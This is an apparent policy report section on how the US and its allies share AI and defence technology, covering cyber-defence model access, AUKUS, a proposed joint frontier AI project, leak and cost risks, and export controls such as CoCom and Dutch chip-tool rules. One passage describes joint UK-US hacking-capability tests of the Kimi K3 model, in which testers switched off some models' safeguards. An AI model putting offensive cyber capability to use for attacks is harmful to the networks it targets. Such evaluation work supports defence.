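OpenAI has taken a broader approach. In April 2026 it briefed US agencies and Five Eyes allies on GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, and put government applicants through the same vetting as commercial customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). It vets users more strictly for more powerful tools. In a statement to Nextgov/FCW, reported in *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026), it argued against limiting advanced tools to "a very small group of approved partners". A wider scheme reaches more of the people who need to fix security flaws, but it gives an attacker more accounts to steal or obtain by deception.

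NATO's communications agency gives the alliance's core institutions access to OpenAI's security models. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, they have used up to 300 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) in a month. That figure shows heavy use but doesn't measure how many attacks NATO prevented.

Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also given access to its tools to ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, and to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and that Ukraine uses them to defend civilian infrastructure. ENISA found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have published fixes. A separate review used several companies' models to check 27 software projects, and maintainers confirmed 95% of 88 suspected flaws. The reviewers tested source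 code, not live systems, so they did not establish how many an attacker could have exploited.

*UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that British government departments found more than 400 security flaws at events where staff tried out frontier models. These are useful results for a few months' work. But no study has compared similar organisations with and without early access, or counted successful attacks before and after, so nobody can yet say how much safer early access made them.

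### Testing Kimi K3 together

To plan repairs, allies need to know how quickly rivals are catching up. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined this in July 2026 by jointly testing the hacking ability of Kimi K3, the Chinese model that Moonshot released on 16 July. CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the weights.

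One test covered 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Models had to turn each flaw into a working attack, with partial credit for intermediate steps. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for the Chinese model GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at such work. But Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most dangerous result, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

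The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it six and seven times.

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would have found those models less helpful for hacking. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-run real network because it had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in.

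The results meant that the coalition still had some of its lead in July 2026, but defenders of weak networks could no longer rely on it. Both governments had the same evidence before the weights became impossible to recall. They could not stop the release, and four days was too short for most repairs, but they could warn exposed organisations.

The partners shared a finding without giving up any technology. Britain brought its own experience, because AISI had already tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It planned to run the same tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were public. The joint assessment does not separate the two institutes' work, so it is hard to tell whether they learned more together than one would have learned alone.

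### AUKUS Pillar II

The most formal case of shared military technology is AUKUS, a partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021. Its first pillar will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. The second, Pillar II, covers joint work on AI and autonomous systems, quantum technology, undersea systems, cyber defence, electronic warfare and hypersonic missiles.

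Licensing was an early obstacle, as it had been for satellite companies. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement for most dual-use exports to Australia and Britain. Since September 2024 the State Department has also let approved companies and agencies in the three countries exchange many military goods, services and technical data with one another without individual licences. The most sensitive technologies remain under the old rules, and passing an item to anyone outside the scheme still requires permission. The Australian government expected the exemption to cover more than 70% of the American defence exports to Australia that had needed State Department licences.

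The exemptions and a series of joint trials are the clearest results so far. In April 2023 the partners flew drones together in England, exchanged AI models and retrained some of them in flight. They later agreed to use common AI software to process sonar data on their P-8 patrol aircraft. In November 2024 they set up a $252 million programme of up to six hypersonic flight tests by 2028. They also plan three radars, one in each country, to track objects far from Earth. Neither the flight tests nor the full radar network was due to be finished by late 2026, so it is too early to judge the partnership by its equipment.

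The Pillar II countries share technology and test results with one another, and each contributes sites and engineers. But the exemptions did not guarantee access to commercial frontier models. The June 2026 restrictions initially applied to users in Britain and Australia as well.

### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield proposes going much further and training frontier models jointly. Under his plan, written in September 2024 and posted online in July 2025, the United States, its democratic allies and leading Western companies would pay for a very large data centre and train models there. They would begin with a pilot, promising in advance to buy the next generation of AI chips for it. If the pilot succeeded, they would decide every year or two whether to build a larger cluster. Chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips first, or only, to the partnership, and private frontier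 projects would then join it or work on smaller models.

Allies could use the finished models by sending queries to a central service. Alternatively, licensed organisations in each country could hold the weights, adapt them for local needs and offer their own service, while inspectors checked for copying and dangerous changes. The central service would protect the weights better.

Belfield's closest precedent for the AI partnership is the American-led programme to develop the F-35 fighter. Its partner countries belong to three tiers, which reflect how much they pay, how much technology they receive, whether their companies can bid for work and when they get the aircraft. Britain was the only partner in the top tier. Belfield uses the tiers as an analogy and doesn't assign countries or payments to tiers in the AI partnership.

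He compares the partnership with a purely private project and a purely American one on seven qualities. He ranks it first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement. He accepts that more members would give spies more chances, and that the F-35 programme was notorious for delays and overspending.

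The weakest part of the plan is its account of who decides. Belfield argues that several governments would be less likely than one to make a reckless decision or plan a surprise attack. Yet he also expects the United States to make the final decisions, because it would not risk being outvoted. The data centre would be in the United States, under American guard. An unhappy ally could complain or leave, but its leverage would depend on what it contributed. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold machines needed for the next generation of chips, while a country that had mainly contributed money would have little left to bargain with.

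Another objection is that pooling could slow innovation. Belfield estimates that the partnership could reduce the number of Western frontier projects from about four to one. Separate companies try different methods, and one can succeed where another fails. A single project would avoid duplicated effort, but a bad technical decision would affect the whole coalition. Belfield recognises this danger but argues that rising costs will concentrate the industry anyway.

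His case depends on that prediction. He expected a frontier training run to cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, and the computing cluster used for it to cost about ten times as much. Governments would have a much stronger reason to step in if companies could not raise such sums, but so far investors have kept paying. Woodward and Rogoyski also report that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Allies can therefore build older models for themselves at falling cost, although frontier models remain expensive.

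China might also see the partnership as a threat. Belfield thinks that China would find an American-only project more frightening, and that the partners could reassure Beijing by sharing some safety records. Whether that would work depends on the allies knowing enough to expose a secret project, which in turn depends on who controls the partnership.

### How much of this is pooling?

These schemes all fit the broad definition, because access is one of the things allies can pool. They differ in what each side contributes and in what an ally would keep if the United States withdrew.

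| Arrangement | American contribution | Allied contribution | What allies would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing and OpenAI's schemes | Use of models | Checking and repairing software | Repairs already made |
| Kimi K3 assessment | Testing | Testing | Results and their own methods |
| AUKUS Pillar II | Technology, money, test sites | Technology, money, test sites | Equipment and know-how already received |
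| Belfield's proposal | Data centre, companies, security | Money, chips, machines, researchers | Any weights already transferred |

Only the Kimi K3 assessment and AUKUS clearly pool capability in both directions. In the cyber schemes, American companies choose the users, and the US government can influence or overrule them. The allies contribute useful work but have no share in the model and no say over its successor. Belfield's partnership would draw much more from allies while leaving the main decisions to Washington.

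Borrowed access may be enough for many defenders, such as a hospital that needs its software repaired but has no use for a frontier laboratory. The hospital's government, though, has to plan for new flaws and new models every year. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allied governments negotiate advance consultation, exemptions for defenders and published criteria for any restriction, and keep local copies of models they can lawfully run. They also point to EuroHPC, Europe's shared supercomputing programme, as a way for smaller countries to pay for the necessary machines. European governments would then have some say over the computers, though they would still import most of the chips.

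## What pooling costs and how it fails

The savings described earlier, such as four allies each paying $1 billion for a $4 billion model, assume that a joint project costs no more than a national one and that nobody passes the results to a rival. Experience with shared weapons programmes makes both assumptions doubtful. Each member may also contribute too little and rely on the others to pay, and a coalition with one joint project may miss ideas that competing projects would have tried.

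### How the risk of a leak grows

Suppose each member of a coalition independently has a 3% chance of leaking a shared secret in any year. The chance that at least one of n members leaks it that year is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which is about 14% for five members and 26% for ten. Over five years, the chance for five members rises to about 53%.

In practice, members share some of their risks. Suppose two of those three percentage points come from a contractor that every member uses, and one comes from each member's own staff. The chance of a leak is then about 7% a year for five members and 11% for ten, lower than the simple calculation suggests, because a new member brings new staff but no new contractor. However, a joint project might attract more spies than separate ones would. If this doubled each member's risk to 6%, and the risks were independent, five members would be about as likely to leak as ten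 members at 3% each.

One careless member can also add more risk than several careful ones combined. If four members each have a 1% risk of a leak and a fifth has a 15% risk, the chance of at least one leak is 18%, and most of that comes from the fifth. Leaks can happen through sales as well as spying. In the 1980s, Toshiba's machine-tool subsidiary and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

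Coalitions usually respond by limiting who can see what. Compartments let people see only what they need for their own work, so one leak exposes only part of the technology. Tiered access reserves the most sensitive material for a few members. If only two of the five members hold a model's weights and the other three send queries to it, the yearly chance that a member leaks the weights falls from 14% to 6%.

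These precautions slow research. Belfield writes that staff at secure government sites work in small windowless rooms without personal devices, often without Slack or Zoom, and undergo vetting that covers their finances, drug habits and sex lives. He expects such rules to make it harder for AI companies to recruit and keep researchers. Many sites also admit only citizens, which would exclude some of the foreign talent that an allied project wants to bring together.

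### Klaus Fuchs and the British mission

The best-known leak from an allied project came from Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, Britain detained him as an enemy national when war broke out and sent him to Canada, then recruited him to its own atomic bomb project in 1941. By the end of that year he had offered the project's secrets to the Soviet Union.

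Two years later Fuchs joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, as a member of the British mission. According to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the British certified that he could be trusted and the Americans accepted this without any inquiry of their own. The project's compartments gave little protection against Fuchs because he was allowed into so many of them. In New York he was one of three Britons with full access to research on gaseous diffusion, a method of separating the uranium needed for a bomb. In August 1944 he moved to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, where the committee believed nobody withheld anything from him.

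Most estimates of the time Klaus Fuchs saved the Soviet programme are between one and two years. Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave that range in a 1950 interview reported in Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Joint Committee estimated that Fuchs and three other people together saved 18 months or more. Georgy Flerov, a physicist in the Soviet programme, thought the spies had saved one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years, while History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* treats two years as conservative.

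Much of the saving came from avoiding mistakes. The United States had built three uranium plants, each using a different process, before it learned that gaseous diffusion was far better than the other two. Fuchs knew that process in detail. But Soviet scientists still had to build their own reactors, make their own plutonium and explosives, and answer many questions that the intelligence didn't resolve. A rival that stole a finished AI model would gain more quickly, because it would need only enough chips to run the model. Stolen notes on training methods would be closer to what Fuchs supplied.

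Keeping the British out would have stopped Fuchs but not David Greenglass, an American machinist at Los Alamos who also passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. It would also have deprived the Manhattan Project of the work of the British scientists, including Fuchs himself, who by MI5's account developed many of the equations and techniques behind the first bombs. An American background check might not have caught him. MI5 investigated him after the war, including the old allegations that he was a communist, and found nothing incriminating.

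The leak also damaged later cooperation. Congress had already ended most nuclear sharing with Britain in 1946. Atomic talks between Britain, the United States and Canada stopped when police arrested Fuchs in early 1950, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), by British government historians.

### The square-root rule

Even if nobody leaks anything, a joint project needs more meetings, contracts and compromises than a national one. Defence economists estimate the extra cost with a rule of thumb. If one country can develop a weapon for C, n countries working together will spend √n × C, or C/√n each if they split the bill equally. By this rule, if one country could build the AI model for $4 billion, the four allies would spend $8 billion building it together, or $2 billion each. That is still a good deal for a country that would otherwise build its own.

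The leading country may do less well, because it usually pays more than an equal share. If the United States would have built the model anyway and pays more than half of the $8 billion, it spends more than it would have alone. It might still join to use its allies' machines and work with their researchers, or for political reasons.

A French official named Delpeche proposed the rule in 1976 as a rough formula. Matthews and Al-Saadi (2021), in *Organisational Complexity of the Eurofighter Typhoon Collaborative Supply Chain*, point out that it has no empirical validation. The nearest thing to a test is in *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001), in which the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, identified five joint programmes with a comparable national option. The table gives each joint programme's total development cost as a percentage of the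 national option's.

| Programme | Partners | Square-root rule | Official estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurofighter | 4 | 200% | 196% |
| Common New Generation Frigate | 3 | 173% | 179% |
| Tornado aircraft | 3 | 173% | 161% |
| Merlin helicopter | 2 | 141% | 143% |
| TRACER armoured vehicle | 2 | 141% | 141% |

The estimates fit the rule almost too well. Officials who knew the rule may have used it to produce them, in which case the agreement would prove very little. The estimates date from when the government approved each programme, and nobody built the national versions, so there are no final costs to compare. The table does show that British officials expected cooperation to be expensive and went ahead because each partner would still pay less.

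The National Audit Office found that 36 joint programmes were running an average of 28 months late, and it blamed cooperation for 11 of those months. Partner governments took a long time to approve each new stage, and companies set up specially for a project were often weak. The auditors attributed a smaller share of the overrun in development costs to cooperation, £145 million of £1.3 billion.

Delpeche's second rule was that development time grows with the cube root of the number of partners, so four partners would take about 59% longer than one. *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations* (Hartley and Braddon, 2014) found no evidence that adding partners lengthens development, although its sample was small. Both could be right if most of the delay comes from having a partner at all.

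### Sharing out the work

Much of the extra cost comes from the way partners divide the work. Governments that pay for a project want jobs and skills in return, so European programmes have often followed *juste retour*, or fair return, under which a country that pays for 30% of a project gets 30% of the work. As a result, a task may not go to the company that is best at it.

Matthews and Al-Saadi describe the results in the Eurofighter Typhoon, which Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain developed together. The partners rejected a British company's much cheaper bid for the flight control system because a consortium had to do the work. Companies in three foreign locations made electronics for the pilot's display from British drawings, then sent them back to Britain for assembly. When the British firm Marconi found a faulty part while testing equipment, it had to return the part to the country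 that had made it and then restart the testing.

Decisions were also slow. The four governments had to agree unanimously, so Spain, which had 13% of the work, could veto any of them. In one year the partner companies planned 585 meetings and held 796. The National Audit Office (2011) called the management arrangements "complex and inefficient". Britain's development costs more than doubled after 1987, to £6.7 billion (Smulian, 2011), though work sharing was only one possible cause.

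Joint production should make each aircraft cheaper, because factories become more efficient as they make more. Consultants working for the National Audit Office estimated that doubling output cuts the unit cost of defence equipment by up to 10%, but that joint programmes get only about half the usual savings. Partners often insist on their own assembly lines, which protects jobs and gives each country a secure supply in wartime.

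An AI coalition could make the same mistake by splitting one training run between data centres in several countries to give each a share of the spending. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was spread out this way. If the main cluster stayed in one place, partners could still get a return through access to the model or contracts for chips and energy.

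Arms buyers have tried other ways to divide work. OCCAR, a European agency that manages joint programmes, balances each country's share over several projects and years, so it can give a job to the best supplier now and compensate the others later. The F-35 fighter programme lets companies compete for contracts, which favours large American and British firms. Matthews and Al-Saadi conclude that both methods have problems. Britain, Italy and Japan plan to run their new fighter project, GCAP, differently from the Typhoon, and a witness warned the UK Parliament against judging GCAP's costs by those of earlier joint aircraft.

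Allies can avoid most of this overhead if they share research instead of building something together, because exchanging results needs far fewer contracts than designing an aircraft. The National Audit Office reported that Britain spent about £40 million a year on joint defence research and received technology that officials valued at £200 million. It also got information valued at another £280 million a year by swapping research it had already paid for. These values are the subjective judgements of the ministry's own experts. The joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 resemble this kind of cooperation.

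### Who pays for something everyone can use

A country has less reason to contribute if it gets the benefit anyway. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser applied this idea to alliances in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). They treated deterrence as a public good, meaning that protecting one ally doesn't leave less protection for the others and that no ally can easily be excluded.

A small example shows why the largest member tends to pay more than its share. Suppose a large ally and a small one can buy protection that covers them both, at a cost of 1 per unit. When they have G units, one more is worth 90/G to the large ally and 10/G to the small one. The large ally buys 90 units, at which point another is worth only its price. Another unit is then worth only 0.11 to the small ally, so it buys nothing. Together they would gain from having 100 units, but neither has a reason to pay for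 the last ten.

Olson and Zeckhauser expected NATO members with larger economies to spend a larger share of their income on defence, and the figures for 1964 generally showed this. The pattern did not hold for NATO's common infrastructure, such as airfields and pipelines, for which members had agreed to pay fixed percentages. The example suggests why, since both allies want 100 units if the large one pays 0.9 of the price of every unit and the small one pays 0.1.

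Later research found that the result depends on the kind of defence. Todd Sandler and John Forbes argued in 1980 that the link between size and spending had weakened after NATO began to rely more on conventional forces in the late 1960s. Troops and tanks mostly protect the places where they are stationed, so a small country can't depend on someone else's as easily as on American nuclear weapons. In 2014, Sandler and Hirofumi Shimizu found signs that larger members were again carrying a disproportionate burden after 2004.

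Spending figures can also exaggerate free-riding. Hartley, in *The Economics of Smart Defense*, notes that the American defence budget pays for forces in the Pacific and at home as well as in Europe, whereas most European members spend mainly on defending themselves. NATO's main remedy for free-riding has been a spending target. At The Hague in 2025, members agreed to more than double the old guideline of 2% of national income, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Governments may miss the target, or meet it without buying what the alliance needs.

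In AI, free-riding should be worst for things that countries can use without helping to pay for them, such as published safety tests and repairs to open-source software. A model's owner, by contrast, can refuse access to anyone who hasn't contributed. Hartley compares such arrangements to a golf club, which charges members for facilities that few of them could afford alone. A coalition could charge for access to its models and spend some of the money on testing and repairs, but an ally without access might turn to a Chinese supplier.

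### One project or several

Separate projects duplicate a lot of work. Hartley counts eight competing types of combat aircraft within NATO, made by companies in seven countries. If those countries had chosen one type, they would have paid for development once and built more than 2,500 of the same aircraft. But if that design had turned out badly, they would all have had a poor aircraft.

Suppose each new method of training AI models has a 30% chance of working. Four projects that try different methods have a 76% chance that at least one succeeds, while four that try the same method still have a 30% chance, at four times the cost of one. So the number of companies matters less than how different their ideas are, and developers who hire from one another and read the same papers may be less varied than they look.

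A joint project can also try several methods itself. The Manhattan Project did this at great cost with its three uranium plants, because nobody knew which process would work best. A wartime government with an almost unlimited budget could afford that, but a coalition under pressure to save money would be tempted to choose one method early, and its members might choose one that gave each of them work. Atlantic Council's *A Better Business Model for Transnational Armaments Cooperation* quotes a complaint about a turboprop engine that went to a European consortium with no experience of working together on such engines, although industry preferred an established supplier. The speaker said the decision had cost billions.

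Supporters of a single AI project also argue that it would be safer. Companies that compete to release the best model have a reason to cut back on testing, and merging them would remove that pressure. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this argument as it applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work as well as people. It concludes that a single project would probably reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project can compete too and governments could limit a race between separate companies through regulation.

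Competition can improve safety. Rival companies examine one another's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell safer products if customers can tell the difference. A single project would lose outside experts who have the knowledge and motive to expose its mistakes. Forethought expects such a project to be bureaucratic and possibly less innovative.

Combining Western chips might lengthen the lead over China and leave more time for testing, or it might prompt China to combine its own developers and speed up. The effect on security is also uncertain, because a single project has fewer systems to defend but is a more valuable target. Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

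A coalition could take a middle course between one project and complete duplication by sharing safety tests, security research and some computing power while several companies continue to train their own models. That would keep most of the variety but reduce the race between the companies less than a single project would. If training becomes so expensive that only one Western project can afford it, as Belfield thinks possible, the coalition will lose this option and have to fund variety within that project.

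### Comparing these costs with those of denial

The costs of denial reach particular companies quickly. When Washington blacklisted Chinese companies, their American suppliers' share prices fell within weeks, and the suppliers' sales fell afterwards. Shareholders and managers know what they have lost and can complain to Congress, as Nvidia did. It is harder to tell how much research the lost revenue would have paid for.

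Taxpayers pay most of the overhead of pooling, starting with the first contracts. Government budgets show the total cost but not how much pooling adds to it, because nobody builds the national alternative for comparison. The companies that receive guaranteed work have a strong incentive to defend the arrangement. Free-riding costs larger members more than smaller ones, but the larger members can at least compare what each country spends.

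A leak can stay hidden for years. Fuchs began spying in 1941, and investigators did not identify him until 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had its bomb. If pooling leads allies to try fewer methods, that loss may never be noticed, because an untried method produces no customer complaints or fall in share price. A government that looks only at reported losses will therefore tend to overestimate the harm from withholding technology from rivals relative to the harm from pooling it.

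Withholding technology from rivals while pooling it among allies could also reduce the variety of research. If export controls cut the revenue of smaller AI and chip companies while a joint project hires their engineers, some of those companies may drop their own research. The coalition would then have fewer alternatives to the joint project and depend on it more heavily.

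## Why restrictions need the cooperation of allies

If a government withholds a technology from a rival but an ally sells the rival a good substitute, the rival keeps its supply and the government's own companies lose the business. The German research institute SWP adds in a 2023 analysis of export controls that the foreign seller can use the extra revenue to outcompete the companies that obeyed the rules.

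When the United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019, the ban did not cover most goods made elsewhere. Companies producing outside the United States took over the orders, and American companies had a reason to move production abroad so they could keep selling to Huawei. Early in the Cold War the United States was the only producer of many advanced technologies, but it now has a monopoly on far fewer. Even where no ally makes a substitute, Washington needs allied customs officers and investigators, because American officials can only do limited checks on where goods end up.

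### Why an ally is tempted to sell

Suppose two allies, A and B, each earn 10 a year by selling equipment to a rival. If one stops, the other takes over its orders and earns 20. If both stop, the rival gets no equipment, and each ally gains security that it values at 14. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B withholds | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 14, 14 | 0, 20 |
| A sells | 20, 0 | 10, 10 |

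Both allies prefer withholding together to selling together. But if A withholds, B earns 20 by selling and only 14 by withholding. If A sells, B earns 10 by selling and nothing by withholding. B therefore sells whether or not A does. A has the same incentives, so both sell and earn 10 each.

Now suppose a third country, the leader, gives technology worth 7 to any ally that withholds. An ally that trusts its partner gets 21 from withholding and 20 from selling, so it withholds. An ally that expects its partner to cheat gets 7 from withholding and 10 from selling, so it still sells. A fine of 7 for selling has the same effect. The reward or fine must exceed 10 to persuade a distrustful ally, but a smaller one can be enough if coalition members can check on one another.

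None of this helps much if an ally thinks the danger is small. If B values the extra security at 5 instead of 14, it would prefer that everyone keep selling. B then disagrees with the policy rather than cheating on it, and evidence about the threat may do more to change its mind than a fine.

Allies face unequal risks when they join American controls. SWP warned in 2023 that China might punish smaller countries such as Japan and the Netherlands for matching the controls while leaving the United States alone. After Canada arrested Huawei's chief financial officer at American request, China detained two Canadians. European governments also want to be sure that joint controls don't mainly benefit American companies.

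### Rewards, threats and agreement about the danger

The leader can offer allies technology, or easier access to it, in return for complying with its restrictions. Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein, in WorldECR (2022), proposed a new export control group whose members would trade with one another under fewer restrictions. Exports from those countries would also be exempt from most American rules that cover foreign-made goods. The United States had just given a similar exemption to governments that joined its controls on Russia. Congress also made the AUKUS licence exemptions conditional on Australia and Britain having export controls comparable to the American ones, and Australia tightened its law in 2024 to qualify.

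A benefit given to allies in return for their cooperation works only while the leading country can withdraw it, as it can with model access, spare parts or licence-free trade. The leader can't take back know-how, but it can refuse to share more, as a Pentagon panel proposed in the Bucy report of 1976 for allies who let know-how reach communist countries.

Instead of paying, the leader can claim legal authority over goods made abroad. Under the American foreign direct product rule, a chip with no American parts can still need an American licence if its maker used American equipment or software. The United States applied the rule to Huawei in August 2020. Because almost every chip factory used American equipment, Huawei lost suppliers that the 2019 ban had not covered.

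The rule is powerful only where American technology is hard to avoid, and each use gives foreign companies a reason to avoid that technology. SWP also expects resentful allies to withhold cooperation on other matters or quietly tolerate evasion by their own companies.

Governments need less payment and pressure to join restrictions when they already agree about the threat. Before 2022, most American allies said their laws let them control little beyond the items on international lists. After Russia invaded Ukraine, a coalition of 38 countries, including Switzerland and Singapore, went well beyond those lists. China's rise in AI has produced no comparable agreement. Joint assessments such as the British and American tests of Kimi K3 could help, because each government sees the same evidence and helps produce it.

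### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, used all of these methods. The United States and its main western European allies created it in November 1949 to limit what the Soviet bloc could buy. It met in Paris and eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

CoCom had no treaty and could not punish anyone. Its members agreed on three lists, covering weapons, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods, and each government enforced them through its own law. Members had to agree unanimously to add or remove an item, or to allow an exception for a particular sale of the more sensitive goods, so one government could block another's export. For less sensitive goods, governments could approve sales themselves and inform the others.

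The veto addressed the fear that a partner would take a sale that another member gave up. A German company that lost a Soviet order could expect the French government to refuse the same order, or at least to need German consent before approving it. Unanimity also made the lists slow to change, so items could stay on them long after they had become ordinary commercial products.

American aid helped hold the arrangement together at first. Under the Battle Act of 1951, the United States could cut off aid to a country that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc. Presidents repeatedly granted waivers because stopping aid would have weakened the allies that the policy was supposed to protect.

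Members argued throughout about how much to restrict. The United States generally wanted longer lists than the Europeans, who had more trade with the East to lose. During the Korean War, the allies adopted stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra controls on China in 1957 over American objections, and most other members followed.

In the 1970s, when relations with Moscow had improved, the United States asked for more exceptions to the rules than any other member. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, it stopped requesting them for its own companies and opposed them for everyone else. Allies had some reason to suspect that the strictness of the rules depended on American foreign policy at the time.

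Neutral states outside CoCom, such as Sweden and Switzerland, posed a further problem because they had advanced industries of their own. From 1985, American law offered easier licensing to non-members that adopted comparable controls. Austria, Finland and Switzerland were among those that later qualified. This arrangement was cheaper than policing their exports from Washington, and it gave their companies something in return for the sales they gave up.

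### The Toshiba and Kongsberg sale

The best-known breach of the CoCom rules began in 1981, when Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four large milling machines for about $17 million. The Norwegian arms company Kongsberg supplied the computer controllers. The machines could move a cutting tool along nine axes at once, enough to shape ship propellers very precisely. Precisely shaped propellers are quieter, which makes submarines harder to find with sonar.

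CoCom members had agreed not to export such machines. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese authorities that it was selling a simpler model, but delivered the restricted machines to a Leningrad shipyard between 1982 and 1984. In December 1985 an employee of the trading company that had helped arrange the deal wrote to CoCom about the sale. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. They began a serious investigation only in 1987, after the United States pressed them with further evidence.

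Members of Congress said that restoring the American advantage in submarine detection could cost as much as $30 billion, more than 1,700 times the value of the contract. Even $1 billion would be almost 60 times its value. The navies of the whole alliance bore the cost of a sale that earned the companies a profit.

It is uncertain how much of that damage the machines caused. Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived, partly because the American naval officer John Walker had sold secrets to Moscow that showed how easily the US Navy could track them. Norwegian police also found that companies in other CoCom countries, including France, had sold the Soviet Union comparable machine tools. Stopping the Toshiba sale might therefore only have delayed the improvement.

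The penalties in Japan were mild. A court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, roughly $16,000, and gave two of its executives suspended prison sentences. The government barred the company from exporting to communist countries for a year. The chairman and president of the parent company, Toshiba, resigned, though Toshiba denied knowing about the sale.

The American response had more force because it threatened access to a much larger market. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary for three years, and barred the US government from buying from the two parent companies for the same period. It allowed exceptions after American companies that depended on Toshiba parts lobbied against a wider ban. Japan had by then raised its maximum prison sentence for export violations from three years to five. The case showed that a shared list of restricted goods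 was not enough while one member checked exports much less carefully than the others.

### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement is weaker

CoCom's members dissolved it in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Two years later, 33 countries, including Russia, began work under its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. Members still agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which many governments copy into their own law. But each government decides for itself whether to approve a sale, and no other member can veto it.

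If the Netherlands refused to sell a listed machine, Japan would have needed Dutch agreement under CoCom to supply one instead, whereas under Wassenaar it could approve the sale on its own. Wassenaar members report some refusals to one another, but a report doesn't oblige anyone else to refuse, and it can arrive after the buyer has found another supplier.

Under its founding text, the Wassenaar Arrangement also "will not be directed against any state or group of states", which makes it poorly suited to a policy about China. Changing its control lists requires consensus, so Russia can block additions, and Wolf and Weinstein point out that the other members can't expel Russia without its agreement. Wolf and Weinstein still want to keep the arrangement for its original purpose of preventing dangerous build-ups of weapons.

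One advantage of its broad membership is that buyers have fewer alternatives when more suppliers follow the same list. A smaller group could agree on stricter rules more easily, but those rules would work only if its members made most of the goods in question, as a very small group does with advanced chipmaking tools.

### Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools

American companies supplied about 42% of the world's chipmaking equipment when Washington imposed its controls in October 2022. Most of the rest came from Japan and the Netherlands. The Dutch government had already stopped ASML from sending its extreme ultraviolet machines to China in 2019, after an American campaign. But Chinese factories could still buy many other Dutch and Japanese tools that were close substitutes for American ones or were needed alongside them.

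In January 2023 the three governments reportedly reached a deal. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect that July. Dutch controls on ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet, followed in September. Neither government named China in its rules, which require licences for exports to many countries.

Chinese buyers had 11 months between the American and Dutch rules to stock up. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 46% in the third quarter of 2023. ASML said it was filling older orders, many of them for machines that make less advanced chips, so the controls were only part of the reason for the rise.

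The alignment also left gaps in servicing and parts. Ending repairs and software updates could gradually reduce the output of machines that China already owns. American rules bar US citizens and companies from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories, even when they supply no American goods. Japan and the Netherlands did not adopt an equally broad rule in 2023, so their engineers could continue much of this work. Chinese toolmakers could also buy foreign components for their own machines.

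The United States rewarded Japan and the Netherlands for their cooperation by exempting their exports when it extended its authority over foreign-made chipmaking equipment in December 2024. It did not exempt exports from South Korea or Singapore. The American government gives up almost nothing by granting such an exemption, and the ally gains control over its own companies' licences.

Congress has since moved from rewards towards pressure. As proposed, the Match Act would bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China, putting up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to the Dutch technology news site IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). A month later the Dutch government rejected the bill because of its effects on Dutch sovereignty and the economy (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It called the bill's reach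 over ASML unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) still reported a possible delay, but the House's final defence bill includes the measure.

Washington has leverage over ASML because the company's machines contain American components. But cutting ASML off would also hurt the United States and its allies, because the factories that make Nvidia's chips depend on those machines. A negotiated Dutch ban would also be easier to enforce, since Dutch officials can inspect ASML's shipments and service contracts directly.

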